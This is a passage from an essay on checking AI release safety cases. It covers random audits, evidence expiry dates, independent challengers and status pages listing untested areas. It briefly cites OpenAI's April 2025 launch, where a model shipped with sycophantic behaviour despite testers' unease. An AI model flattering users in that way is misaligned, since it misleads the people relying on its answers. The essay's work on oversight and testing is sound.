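Random manual audits can find problems that nobody thought to plant. A reviewer picks passed claims at random, opens the evidence and checks whether it supports them. If 60 randomly chosen links between claims and evidence contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 5%, by the 3/*n* rule. Random audits are poor at finding a single serious mistake. If one of 200 links is wrong, a random audit of ten has a 5% chance of including it. The developer should therefore always audit the links that matter most and choose the rest at random.

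Expiry dates limit how long an unnoticed change can undermine the evidence. They don't help when a test measures the wrong thing, because rerunning the test renews the date without correcting what it measures. If 40 items expire on one day, their owners may renew them without reading them, so it is better to spread the dates out.

Independent challenge is a more promising way to find missing hazards. The challenger should be someone who didn't write the safety case and doesn't depend on the release going ahead. Automation bias affects teams, so the challenger should read a sample of the assistant's answers before seeing the score. A language model can suggest doubts, but one related to the assistant may make the same errors. The challenger also needs some authority. OpenAI's testers had voiced their unease, but the launch went ahead because nothing in the process required OpenAI to resolve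 it first. A developer could require a written answer to each objection and delay the release until a named person accepts the answer.

A status page can also show what the pipeline did not test. Beside "9 failures in 2,000", the coding assistant's page could list split requests, conversations of more than ten turns and any language that appears in live traffic but not in the test set. Such a list can include only known gaps, but those matter too. Before April 2025, such a page at OpenAI could have listed sycophancy as a risk that was under discussion but had no launch test.

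The evidence for these four measures comes mostly from incidents and plausible reasoning, not from trials. OpenAI, Anthropic and CrowdStrike announced their changes after incidents, and their incident reports do not compare error rates before and after the changes. A developer could run a modest trial by giving reviewers a set of releases, some with planted faults, and showing the list of untested areas to a random half of the reviewers. The trial would show whether the list helps reviewers catch more faults and whether it leads them to reject more good releases.
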